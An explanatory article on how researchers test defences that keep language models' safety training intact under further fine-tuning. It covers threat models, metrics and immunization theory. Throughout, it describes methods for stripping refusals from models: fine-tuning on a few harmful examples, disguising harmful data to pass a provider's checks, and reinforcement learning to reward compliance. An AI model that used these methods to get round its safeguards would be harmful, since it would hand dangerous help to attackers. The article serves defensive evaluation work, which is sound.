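# Threat models and adversary suites for testing fine-tuning defences

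## What does it mean for safety training to survive further training?

A fine-tuning defence is a change to an AI model, or to how its developer trains it, that should keep the model safe after somebody else trains it further. Developers teach language models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud. Anyone who can continue the training can undo that teaching, often for very little money, and researchers have proposed dozens of defences in the past few years. They test a defence by attacking it. The test needs an adversary, which is an attacker whose access, data, method, budget and goal the researchers specify, and a threat model, which states the adversaries the defence should withstand and what counts as success for them. Both affect the result, because a defence that holds against one adversary may fail against another that merely takes larger training steps.

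### Training, and training again

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets these weights by having the network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge, including some that its developer would rather not pass on, but it only continues text and has no settled habit of helping or refusing.

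The developer adds those habits afterwards, with much less data. In instruction tuning, the model trains on sample requests paired with good answers. Some of these requests are harmful, and the right answer to them is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model trains to produce answers that human raters prefer. Safety training is the part of this training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or withhold dangerous capabilities.

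Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on selected data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, or a software firm might use its own code. Safety training and fine-tuning both change the same weights by gradient descent, so the later training can overwrite the earlier.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less because it freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. The product of each pair is added to the original matrix as a correction. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a pair of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. LoRA can still change the model's behaviour as much as full fine-tuning can.

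Who can do any of this depends on how the developer released the model. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, defines a closed model in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface. The developer can see who uses it, restrict it or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall it. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains a private copy and gives the customer access to it, but the weights never leave the provider's machines. The provider can screen the data, add safety examples to it, or test the tuned model before handing it over. With open weights, the developer can do none of this. Releasing a fix later doesn't help much either. The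 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix works only where downstream developers choose to install it.

### The 2023 demonstration

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of access. They fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service, where they controlled only the number of passes over the data, and ran full fine-tuning on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests they had written, 30 in each of 11 categories from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers graded 5.

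| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.)

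The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama it took five gradient steps. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the training had changed how the models responded to harmful requests in general, not just made them memorize ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training of that period made "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

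The cases in the lower half of the table are in some ways harder for a defender because they involve no attacker. Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets of everyday instructions, and one pass over either weakened the safety training of both models. Larger training steps and smaller batches made the damage worse. More passes over Alpaca did not necessarily do so, and Qi and colleagues suspected that overfitting had begun to reduce the models' ability to answer any request well, including harmful ones. This matters for measurement because a model can look safer after an attack only because the attack has damaged its general ability to answer.

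They also tried a remedy that a provider could impose, mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the rate before the attack. Someone who had downloaded a model's weights would leave the safety examples out.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models now, but the weakness persists in 2026 tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found at least one attack on each that made it highly compliant with harmful requests while largely preserving its general ability. Harmless data can also do more damage than Qi's team saw. Five of the seven open-weight models in *Skin-Deep* (2026) initially complied with 4% or less of harmful requests. After LoRA fine-tuning on 25 harmless examples, all seven complied with at least 96%. Differences in data and training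 settings may account for the gap between this 96% and the 16% Qi's team found, which is a reason to distrust any single test.

### Refusal and ignorance

"Safety" covers two properties here, and a defence may protect either. One is refusal, where the model has the dangerous knowledge or skill but withholds it. The other is ignorance, where the model never acquired the knowledge or skill, or has lost it. The two can look much alike to someone typing a harmful request, but they differ under fine-tuning. To overcome refusal, an attacker only has to change how the model responds. To overcome ignorance, the attacker has to teach the model the missing content, which requires data that contains it.

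OpenAI researchers tested the removal of refusals separately from gains in capability when they attacked the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Separately, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using specialist data and a web browser or terminal. They assumed an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The biology scores rose substantially, but the researchers attributed this partly to the model no longer refusing and only partly to new ability. To separate these effects, an experimenter must also measure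 a version of the model with only its refusals removed.

Developers who want a model to lack hazardous knowledge usually start by filtering its training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining text for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not gone through the same cut, and compared the two. Their biology results were about the same. So a developer can filter data this heavily and still end up with a model that has the hazardous knowledge.

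The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a clearer effect for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it withheld cyber-related material in the later stages of training. According to The News, in *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the released model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a comparison version without the filtering scored 90.5%. Even if these figures are accurate, the loss of skill is modest. They also don't show how quickly someone with the right data could restore the missing 9.5 points through further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments under malicious fine-tuning for this reason. It also names curation of training data as a route to tamper-resistant open models, where tampering means any change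 to a model's weights or internal activations.

### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a successful defence must meet. Immunization is a defence that a developer builds into a model before release, so that a harmful task becomes hard to learn while other tasks stay learnable. The paper assumes an attacker who has enough harmful data to train on but can run too few training steps to build a comparable model from scratch.

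The condition that everybody thinks of is resistance. Let M′(t) be the immunized model after t steps of harmful training, let f be some measure of harmfulness, and let φ be the highest level of harmfulness that the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires

f(M′(t)) ≤ φ for every t,

so that no amount of training gets the attacker past the threshold. Weak resistance concedes that the attacker will get there eventually and tries to make the number of steps as large as possible, ideally larger than the attacker can afford. It is a claim about price, and it means little without a figure for the attacker's budget.

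Rosati and colleagues suggest setting φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. This is a demanding standard, since fine-tuning must gain the attacker nothing. They also mention a looser one, under which the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They regard meeting this looser standard as a first research goal for difficult datasets, not as an actual defence. Many published results meet only the looser standard.

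Stability requires that, before any attack, the immunized model perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Without this requirement, a developer could trivially produce a model that resists attacks by scrambling its weights. Rosati and colleagues add that immunization should not make the model easier to trick with prompts.

A defence also has to generalize, because the defender never sees the attacker's dataset and the harmful examples in it will differ from those used to build the defence. In-domain generalization means that the defence works against new examples of the same kind of harm, as when a developer immunizes a model on one set of toxic texts and a tester attacks with another. Cross-domain generalization, which is harder, means that it works against a different kind of harm, as when the developer immunizes against toxic text and the tester trains the model to answer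 dangerous questions. How much generalization to realistically expect from immunization was an open question in 2024.

The final condition, trainability, is that the immunized model should learn a harmless task to about the same level as the original, in about the same number of steps. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for any purpose is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But they expect that people with innocent projects would then start removing the defence to get their work done. Trainability is also most of what makes an open-weight model worth releasing.

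The framework's creators acknowledge that it covers only supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker supplies requests with the desired answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's team used a year later, and direct editing of a model's weights. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use three requirements instead of four. They keep stability and trainability under other names and fold generalization into resistance by requiring that the attack fail under "any feasible adaptation strategy". This wording is better for an open-weight release, where the defender can't control the attacker's strategy, although no experiment can test every strategy.

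### The measures

Testing each condition requires a metric. The most common one for resistance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which the attack counts as a success. Some researchers also report the refusal rate. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for instance, reports that after LoRA fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Google's small Gemma-2-2B model had attack success rates above 0.70 and refusal rates below 0.30 on all three sets of test prompts.

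The trouble lies in the word "success". Many evaluators count any answer that is not a refusal, and such an answer may be rambling, evasive or wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a graded harm score to replace the yes-or-no count. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that then shrinks to the range 0 to 1:

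score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal sets "refused" to 1 and the score to 0. A compliant answer rated 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness scores 0.625. A fluent but nonsensical answer correctly scores close to 0.

To check the StrongREJECT score, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers for how fully the model had complied. Searching the text for phrases of refusal overstated harm by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by about 0.01. Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT themselves, but a later comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), also found that it did consistently well on two datasets. The same comparison found that evaluators in general do worse on ambiguous answers that are not refusals, and nearly all answers after a successful fine-tuning attack are non-refusals.

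StrongREJECT also cannot test whether a model could help with something truly dangerous. It uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A high score therefore shows only that a model complies and makes sense. A defence that relies on the model's ignorance needs a test in the dangerous subject itself, like the biology and hacking evaluations that OpenAI used.

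Researchers measure general ability with ordinary benchmarks, often MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning. They run it before an attack to check stability, and after the attack to check whether the attacker still has a working model. Many tests set a utility bound, the largest loss of general ability that an attack may cause and still count as successful. With the 10% bound that Hossain and colleagues use, a model that scored 50% on MMLU-Pro before the attack must score at least 45% after it.

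The last measure compares a defended model with an undefended one. It is the Similarity Gap Ratio (SGR), which came out of work on image generators (hence "similarity", the likeness between a generated picture and an artist's style) and has since spread to image classifiers and language models:

SGR = 100 × (U_undefended − U_defended) / U_undefended

U is performance on the harmful task after the attack. Suppose the same attack brings an undefended model to a harm score of 0.60 and a defended model to 0.48. The difference is 0.12, which is 20% of 0.60, so the SGR is 20. This means the defence has taken away 20% of what the attacker would otherwise have gained.

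SGR is a relative measure, so a reader needs both values of U as well as the ratio to judge a defence. In this example the SGR is 20, but the attacker still ends up with a model that scores 0.48. Scores of 0.10 and 0.08 would also give an SGR of 20, even though the attack would have hardly worked on either model. Any positive SGR satisfies only the looser of Rosati's two standards.

SGR can also fall below zero, when the attack works better on the defended model than on the undefended one. If the defended model had reached 0.66 in the example, the SGR would be −10. Li and colleagues report a negative SGR for an image generator that a developer had immunized against imitating one painter's style. The SGR was 23.57 under the expected attack but dropped to −1.53 when the attacker altered the training images and their captions. Li's team concluded that the immunized model had become more vulnerable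 than the undefended one. But −1.53 is within one standard deviation (1.57) of zero, so it is safer to conclude only that the protection was gone.

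## Who might undo the safety training, and by what kinds of fine-tuning?

Li's result with the image generator shows why we need to know which attackers a defence covers before we can judge a claim that it works. Those who might undo the safety training range from a company that means no harm and fine-tunes a model to sort its mail, to an organisation with millions of dollars and its own machine-learning engineers.

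### What a threat model has to state

A complete threat model covers the adversary's access to the model, its control over the data and the training procedure, its knowledge of the defence, its budget, the order in which the adversary and defender move, the adversary's goal, and the result that counts as success.

Attackers with more access to a model often have more control over its fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the weights and a free choice of data, training objective, optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), learning rate (the size of the training steps) and number of steps. A customer of a fine-tuning service, as in Qi's attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, has far less access and control.

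*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a release that falls in between. The developer publishes most of the weights but locks a small safety-critical part, for example by encrypting it, and the attacker trains only what remains open. The threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the locked part, on the grounds that this takes much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If so, the exclusion is a limit on the attacker's resources, and the results cover only people who fine-tune the model in the usual way.

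The attacker has the advantage of moving second. As Zloczower and colleagues point out, the defender commits to one defence before release, and the attacker then examines the released weights and decides how long to train. Researchers also publish their defences, so it's safest to assume that the attacker knows how they work.

An attacker's resources include skills, data and patience as well as computing time. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary for gpt-oss who had machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the means to collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. That limit is sensible, because anyone who could train such a model would have little use for the released one. Patience matters because an attack that fails at one learning rate may succeed at another, so a researcher who tests only one configuration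 is in effect assuming that the attacker gives up after one failure. Hossain and colleagues allow 40 trials with different settings for each attack on each model.

An attacker usually wants a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well. A defence can therefore either keep the model from learning to comply or make its general ability collapse when it does. The definition of a successful attack should include both compliance and general ability. When Hossain's team searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without any limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged might comply with every request but give little useful help. Hossain and colleagues concede that not every attacker needs to preserve general ability, and someone who only wants abusive messages in bulk might well accept the damage.

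### The worst case

These pieces fit into one formula. Let M be the released model and A the set of attacks that the threat model allows. An attack a turns M into a new model, a(M). Let H measure harm, let U measure general ability, and let ε be the utility bound. The worst case is

H*(M) = max over a in A of H(a(M)), subject to U(a(M)) ≥ (1 − ε) × U(M).

In Hossain's tests, H is the StrongREJECT score, U is the MMLU-Pro score and ε is 0.10. Each attack in A is a complete specification, down to the learning rate and random seed, so "harmful LoRA fine-tuning" covers more attacks than any experimenter can run.

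Suppose a tester tries three settings. The first gives a harm score of 0.15, the second gives 0.62 with a 4% loss of ability, and the third gives 0.80 with a 25% loss. Under a 10% bound the third doesn't count, so the tester reports 0.62. Someone who had stopped after the first setting would have reported 0.15 for the same model. Neither figure is the worst case, because an untried setting might do better. Adding attacks to the test can raise the maximum but never lower it, so any test gives only a lower bound on the harm that an attacker can achieve. (Measurement noise complicates this slightly. The best of 40 trials may owe part of its score to luck with the test prompts, and a fresh set of prompts would correct for that.)

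A test that only prompts the released model gives an even weaker bound, because it covers only attackers who leave the model unchanged. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same point about standard evaluations of open-weight models and asks developers to consider the full range of modified versions that might appear after release.

The order of moves also has a mathematical form. Write D(M) for the model after the developer has applied a defence D. A developer who must commit first faces the left side of this inequality, and one who learns the attack in advance faces the right side:

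min over D of max over a of H(a(D(M))) ≥ max over a of min over D of H(a(D(M))).

The left side is always at least as large as the right side. So researchers who tune a defence against a known attack and report the result for that same attack are measuring an easier problem than the one a developer faces at release.

### Three kinds of actor

The same weights may reach people with very different aims and powers. The table shows three such groups and the defences a developer or provider can still use in each case.

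| Actor | What the actor controls | Defence before fine-tuning | Defence during or after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user who adapts a model | The data; with open weights, the whole procedure | Possible | Possible if the user adopts it or a provider imposes it |
| Hostile customer of a fine-tuning service | The data and a few settings | Possible | Possible, because the provider runs the training |
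| Hostile holder of open weights | Everything | Possible | Nobody can enforce it |

### Honest users

Qi's team showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a harmless dataset can weaken a model's refusals. In *SafeGene* (2026), Wang, Kou and colleagues measured this effect on four everyday tasks, as a baseline for a repair method. The tasks were sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They fine-tuned five models on each task, using 9,000 training examples per task, then put three sets of harmful requests to each model. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three sets, and the rates after fine-tuning are also averaged over the four tasks.

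| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| All five | 32.2% | 39.9% |

The three Qwen models lost ten points or more, while GLM-4-9B hardly changed. The effect also depended on the task. Training on sorting news stories raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance rate from 41.0% to 60.0%, but training on the yes-or-no questions slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's, from 36.7% to 34.1%. An honest user can't tell in advance whether fine-tuning will make their model comply more often, so it makes sense to test the tuned model.

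The direction of change in this table is more reliable than the levels. A small moderation model classified the answers, and it labelled about a third of them harmful even before fine-tuning. As a check, Wang and colleagues used a more general language model to classify a sample of answers from Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning, it labelled 80 of 2,400 answers harmful, or about 3%, compared with the moderation model's 43%. Its count before fine-tuning was 56, so it also showed an increase in harmful answers.

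Other 2026 experiments had similar results. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless instructions and saw harmfulness rise in several of 11 categories. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. The 0.35 probably overstates the harm an honest user would cause by accident, because Hossain's team kept the most harmful result from its trials, and such a user has no reason to search for the settings that damage safety most.

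The gap between 0.35 and 0.85 suggests that a defence could work against accidents but not against attackers. Hossain's team found one such defence, CRL, which reshapes a model's internal representations. It lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average after harmful fine-tuning at 0.85. A single average over all the tests would hide this difference.

Honest users can also repair a model after fine-tuning, because they want it to be safe. For one such repair, SafeGene, the developers store the difference between a safe model and a deliberately degraded copy as a small set of added weights. They attach these to each newly tuned model after briefly adjusting their strength. In Wang's tests, this reduced the average attack success rate from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the rate before fine-tuning, and accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%.

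*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats accidental erosion of safety training as a supply-chain risk, in which a company downloads a model that somebody else's fine-tuning has made less safe. The company applies a patch before deciding whether to release the model to its users. Those users are the attackers in this threat model, and they can reach the patched model only through its chat or tool interface. A good result would therefore not show whether the patch protects against someone who has the weights and can remove it.

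### Customers of a fine-tuning service

A provider that runs the training can change the training objective itself. Goel and colleagues do this with a method they call adaptive regularization. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model minimizes its error on the customer's examples. Their method adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, and makes the penalty heavier when a batch of examples looks risky:

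loss = (1 − β) × error on the examples + β × distance from the original model

β = 0.1 + 0.8 × s

Here s is a risk score between 0 and 1, produced either by a language model that judges answers or by a small classifier that takes the original model's internal activity as input. When a batch is harmless and s is near 0, the customer's data get about 90% of the weight, and training proceeds almost as usual. Their weight drops to about 10% when the batch is clearly harmful.

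Goel and colleagues compared this method with defences that act at other stages. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the models.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 96–97% |
| Vaccine (disturbs internal activations during safety training) | Before fine-tuning | 86–89% |
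| LISA (alternates between safety data and the customer's data) | During | 63–69% |
| Antidote (deletes weights linked to harmful answers) | After | 59–64% |
| Constrained fine-tuning (holds the opening words of each answer near the original) | During | 4–14% |
| Adaptive regularization | During | 2–9% |

These figures come from the team that developed the winning method. The models had also apparently seen the test questions, since the 300 training examples and the success rates came from the same benchmark of 300 harmful requests. On four other sets of requests, the undefended models gave harmful answers between 31% and 85% of the time, which is a better guide to how far the attack carried over to new requests. Adaptive regularization kept the average at or below about 11% on all four sets.

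Even with these reservations, the comparison shows that how well a defence works depends heavily on who does the fine-tuning. The two strongest defences work only if the person training the model keeps the penalty in the loss. A provider can insist on that, but someone with a copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss. Of the five defences, only Vaccine is already in the model when the attacker receives it, and it did worst.

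Customers can disguise harmful training data to get it past a provider's checks, which is one reason to test the tuned model as well as screen the data.

### People who hold the weights

Hossain and colleagues concentrate on alignment-stage defences, which developers build in before release, because people who have downloaded the weights can skip any defence applied later. Some defences combine alignment-stage parts with later ones. Antibody, for example, changes the model's safety training and also reweights the customer's examples during later fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues leave the reweighting out of their analysis because it requires a provider. Readers should check which part of a combined defence produced a good result before assuming the result holds for open weights.

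For a popular open-weight model, the skill of the average user is a poor guide to the attacks that a defence must withstand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. But those users can still download a version that one competent person has fine-tuned and uploaded. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

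### What the attacks vary

In each of these settings, an attacker must also choose a kind of fine-tuning. Attacks in the literature differ mainly in the data, the weights that training can change, the language, the training signal and the kind of safety they target.

The data may be entirely harmful, entirely harmless or a mixture. Goel and colleagues tested mixtures by adding harmful examples to the Alpaca instructions in proportions from 1% to 9%. Without a defence, the average attack success rate across their five models barely changed, from 82% with 1% harmful data to 83% with 9%. Their standard training set-up used 20 passes over the data, so a model would have seen even a rare example many times. A customer of a fine-tuning service has a reason to dilute harmful data, since a mostly harmless dataset draws less attention. An attacker with open weights has nobody to hide from, so Hossain's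 team used 100% harmful data even for attacks that other researchers had designed for use against services.

The attacker can update all the weights or use LoRA. A defence might resist only one of these, because LoRA confines each change to a few directions in the weight space. But the two methods worked about equally well against the 21 models in Hossain's study, with average harm scores of 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

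Fine-tuning on other languages tests whether a defence built from harmful examples in English covers harmful content or only English phrasing. Hossain and colleagues include a multilingual attack for this purpose, and it reached an average of 0.76.

The training signal makes a deeper difference. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker supplies each request x with a desired answer y, and training minimizes

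−log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training maximizes the expected score r(x, y). The attacker then needs requests and a grader but no harmful answers to copy. This matters most for skills that the attacker doesn't have, because it can be far easier to check whether a program broke into a test machine than to write one that does.

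The published evidence rarely shows whether a defence that makes harmful answers hard to imitate also slows down reinforcement learning. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that the evaluations typically used one supervised run, with the loss, optimizer, amount of data and range of settings chosen in advance.

Finally, attackers differ in whether they want to remove a model's refusals or teach it knowledge it lacks, which may mean further pretraining on specialist documents. Most experiments described so far in this section only remove refusals. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most thorough public example that covers both goals.

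### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open-weight models. They wanted to know how dangerous the model could become once its refusals were gone, and whether releasing it would give attackers anything they didn't already have.

They continued training a near-final version with the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. For biology, they used public and internal datasets. For hacking, they used 264 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating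 known biological threats. They also compared the attacked biology model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from other companies.

The biology results depended on the kind of question. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0 because it refused to answer. After the attack, it exceeded the expert baseline of 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the attacked model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at this skill. It beat o3 on one of the company's four biology tests, by one point. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

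Fine-tuning barely changed the hacking results. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In a simulated network that required chaining several steps together, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The original model never refused on these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. More attempts would help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75%. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

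In terms of the formula, this is a lower bound from an unusually well-equipped attacker. Wallace and colleagues say the true value may be higher because their specialist datasets were fairly small and their tools were simple. They also didn't put the filtered biology documents back through pretraining, which might have added more knowledge than reinforcement learning could. In comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models, however, they probably overstated what it would add to an attacker's existing options, because they tested the other models without fine-tuning them.

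OpenAI reported in the gpt-oss model card that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the tests and concluded that the attacked model did not reach High in either field. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. One that METR considered urgent was to report refusals separately from lack of ability, which OpenAI did. Another was to publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outside readers can therefore see an estimate of the worst case for gpt-oss but can't check it against the level that OpenAI would have rated High.

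By 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* was calling it necessary to test a model's capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro that year, but its figures for the model do not come from such a test.

METR also pointed to an actor that OpenAI's threat model leaves out, a biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI assumed. The start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Someone with worse intentions could then start from those weights, with the expensive part of the work already done.

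## What does a linear probe show about a defence, and what does it miss?

OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with its own reinforcement-learning system and a large budget. Much of the mathematics of immunization assumes a far weaker attacker, who trains only a linear probe. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer turns those features into an answer. A linear probe replaces that final layer. Training one means keeping the rest of the network frozen and fitting one weight per feature, so that the weighted sum predicts something new, such as the make of a car in a photograph.

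Probes have two uses in tests of defences. A probe can serve as the attack, in which case the test measures how fast it learns a harmful task from the released features. It can also serve as a diagnostic for whether the features contain a given piece of information at all. The two uses are easy to confuse, but a defence can slow the attack greatly and still leave all the information in place.

### The probe as attacker

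Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used the probing attacker to give immunization an exact definition. Let X_H be the attacker's inputs (one row per example), Y the desired outputs, θ the feature extractor and w the probe's weights. In the case that they analyse in full, θ is a square matrix, so the features are simply X_H θ. The attacker keeps θ fixed and chooses w to minimize

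‖X_H θ w − Y‖².

The speed of gradient descent on this problem depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Apart from a constant factor, it is

H_H(θ) = θᵀ K_H θ, where K_H = X_Hᵀ X_H.

K_H describes how the attacker's inputs vary. Y does not appear, so the defender has to anticipate the attacker's inputs but not what the attacker wants to predict from them. (An attacker who alters the inputs also changes K_H, and may escape the defence that way.)

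The condition number κ of the Hessian is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, or the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. If w* is the best set of weights and w_t is the set after t steps of gradient descent with a suitable constant step size, then

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × ‖w_0 − w*‖².

When κ is large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the bound shrinks slowly.

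Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 1/k in another, so that κ = k. With a step size of 1, gradient descent removes the error in the steep direction in one step. In the shallow direction, each step multiplies the error by (1 − 1/k). Cutting that error to a tenth takes 22 steps when k = 10 and about 2,302 steps when k = 1,000. The best constant step size only about halves these counts, because any step size above 2 makes the weights diverge in the steep direction.

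Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three requirements. H_P is the Hessian for a harmless task, and the identity matrix I represents probing the raw inputs without a feature extractor.

- κ(H_H(θ)) ≫ κ(H_H(I)), so the harmful task is much slower to learn from the immunized features than from the raw inputs.
- κ(H_P(θ)) ≤ κ(H_P(I)), so the harmless task is no slower to learn.
- The lowest loss that anyone can reach on the harmless task with the immunized features is about as low as with an extractor trained freely for that task.

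These match weak resistance, trainability and stability in Rosati's framework from the year before. The definition has no counterpart to generalization.

Immunization is limited because the same θ has to serve both the harmful and harmless tasks. If the inputs for both tasks vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no θ can maximize the condition number for the harmful task while minimizing it for the harmless one. In that case, shrinking a feature that the attacker needs also hurts the honest user.

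To find a good θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the ordinary training loss on the harmless task. For a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the penalties are

R_well = ½ σ_max² − ½ mean(σᵢ²)

R_ill = 1 / (½ mean(σᵢ²) − ½ σ_min²).

For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, R_well is 0.75 and R_ill is 1.33. If the values are 10 and 1, R_well rises to 24.75 and R_ill falls to 0.04. Minimizing R_well on the harmless Hessian therefore pulls its singular values together, and minimizing R_ill on the harmful Hessian pushes them apart. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, gradient descent on R_well alone lowers the condition number at every step, and gradient descent on R_ill alone raises it. They have no such proof for the combined loss, and they say the balance between the penalties needs tuning.

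The experiments tested the method on linear models and on two image classifiers that the theory doesn't cover, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet photos. The "harmful" tasks were ordinary stand-ins, such as predicting house prices or recognizing car models. The table compares immunized features with raw inputs for the linear models, and the immunized network with the original one for the image classifiers. The last column gives the researchers' own summary measure, the relative immunization ratio, which divides the change on the harmful task by the change on the harmless one.

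| Model | Harmful task | Harmful κ multiplied by | Harmless κ multiplied by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | House sale price | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 |
| Linear | Handwritten digits | 6.3 | 0.149 | 70 |
| ResNet18 | Car models | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| ResNet18 | Country of a photo | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 |
| ViT | Car models | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 |
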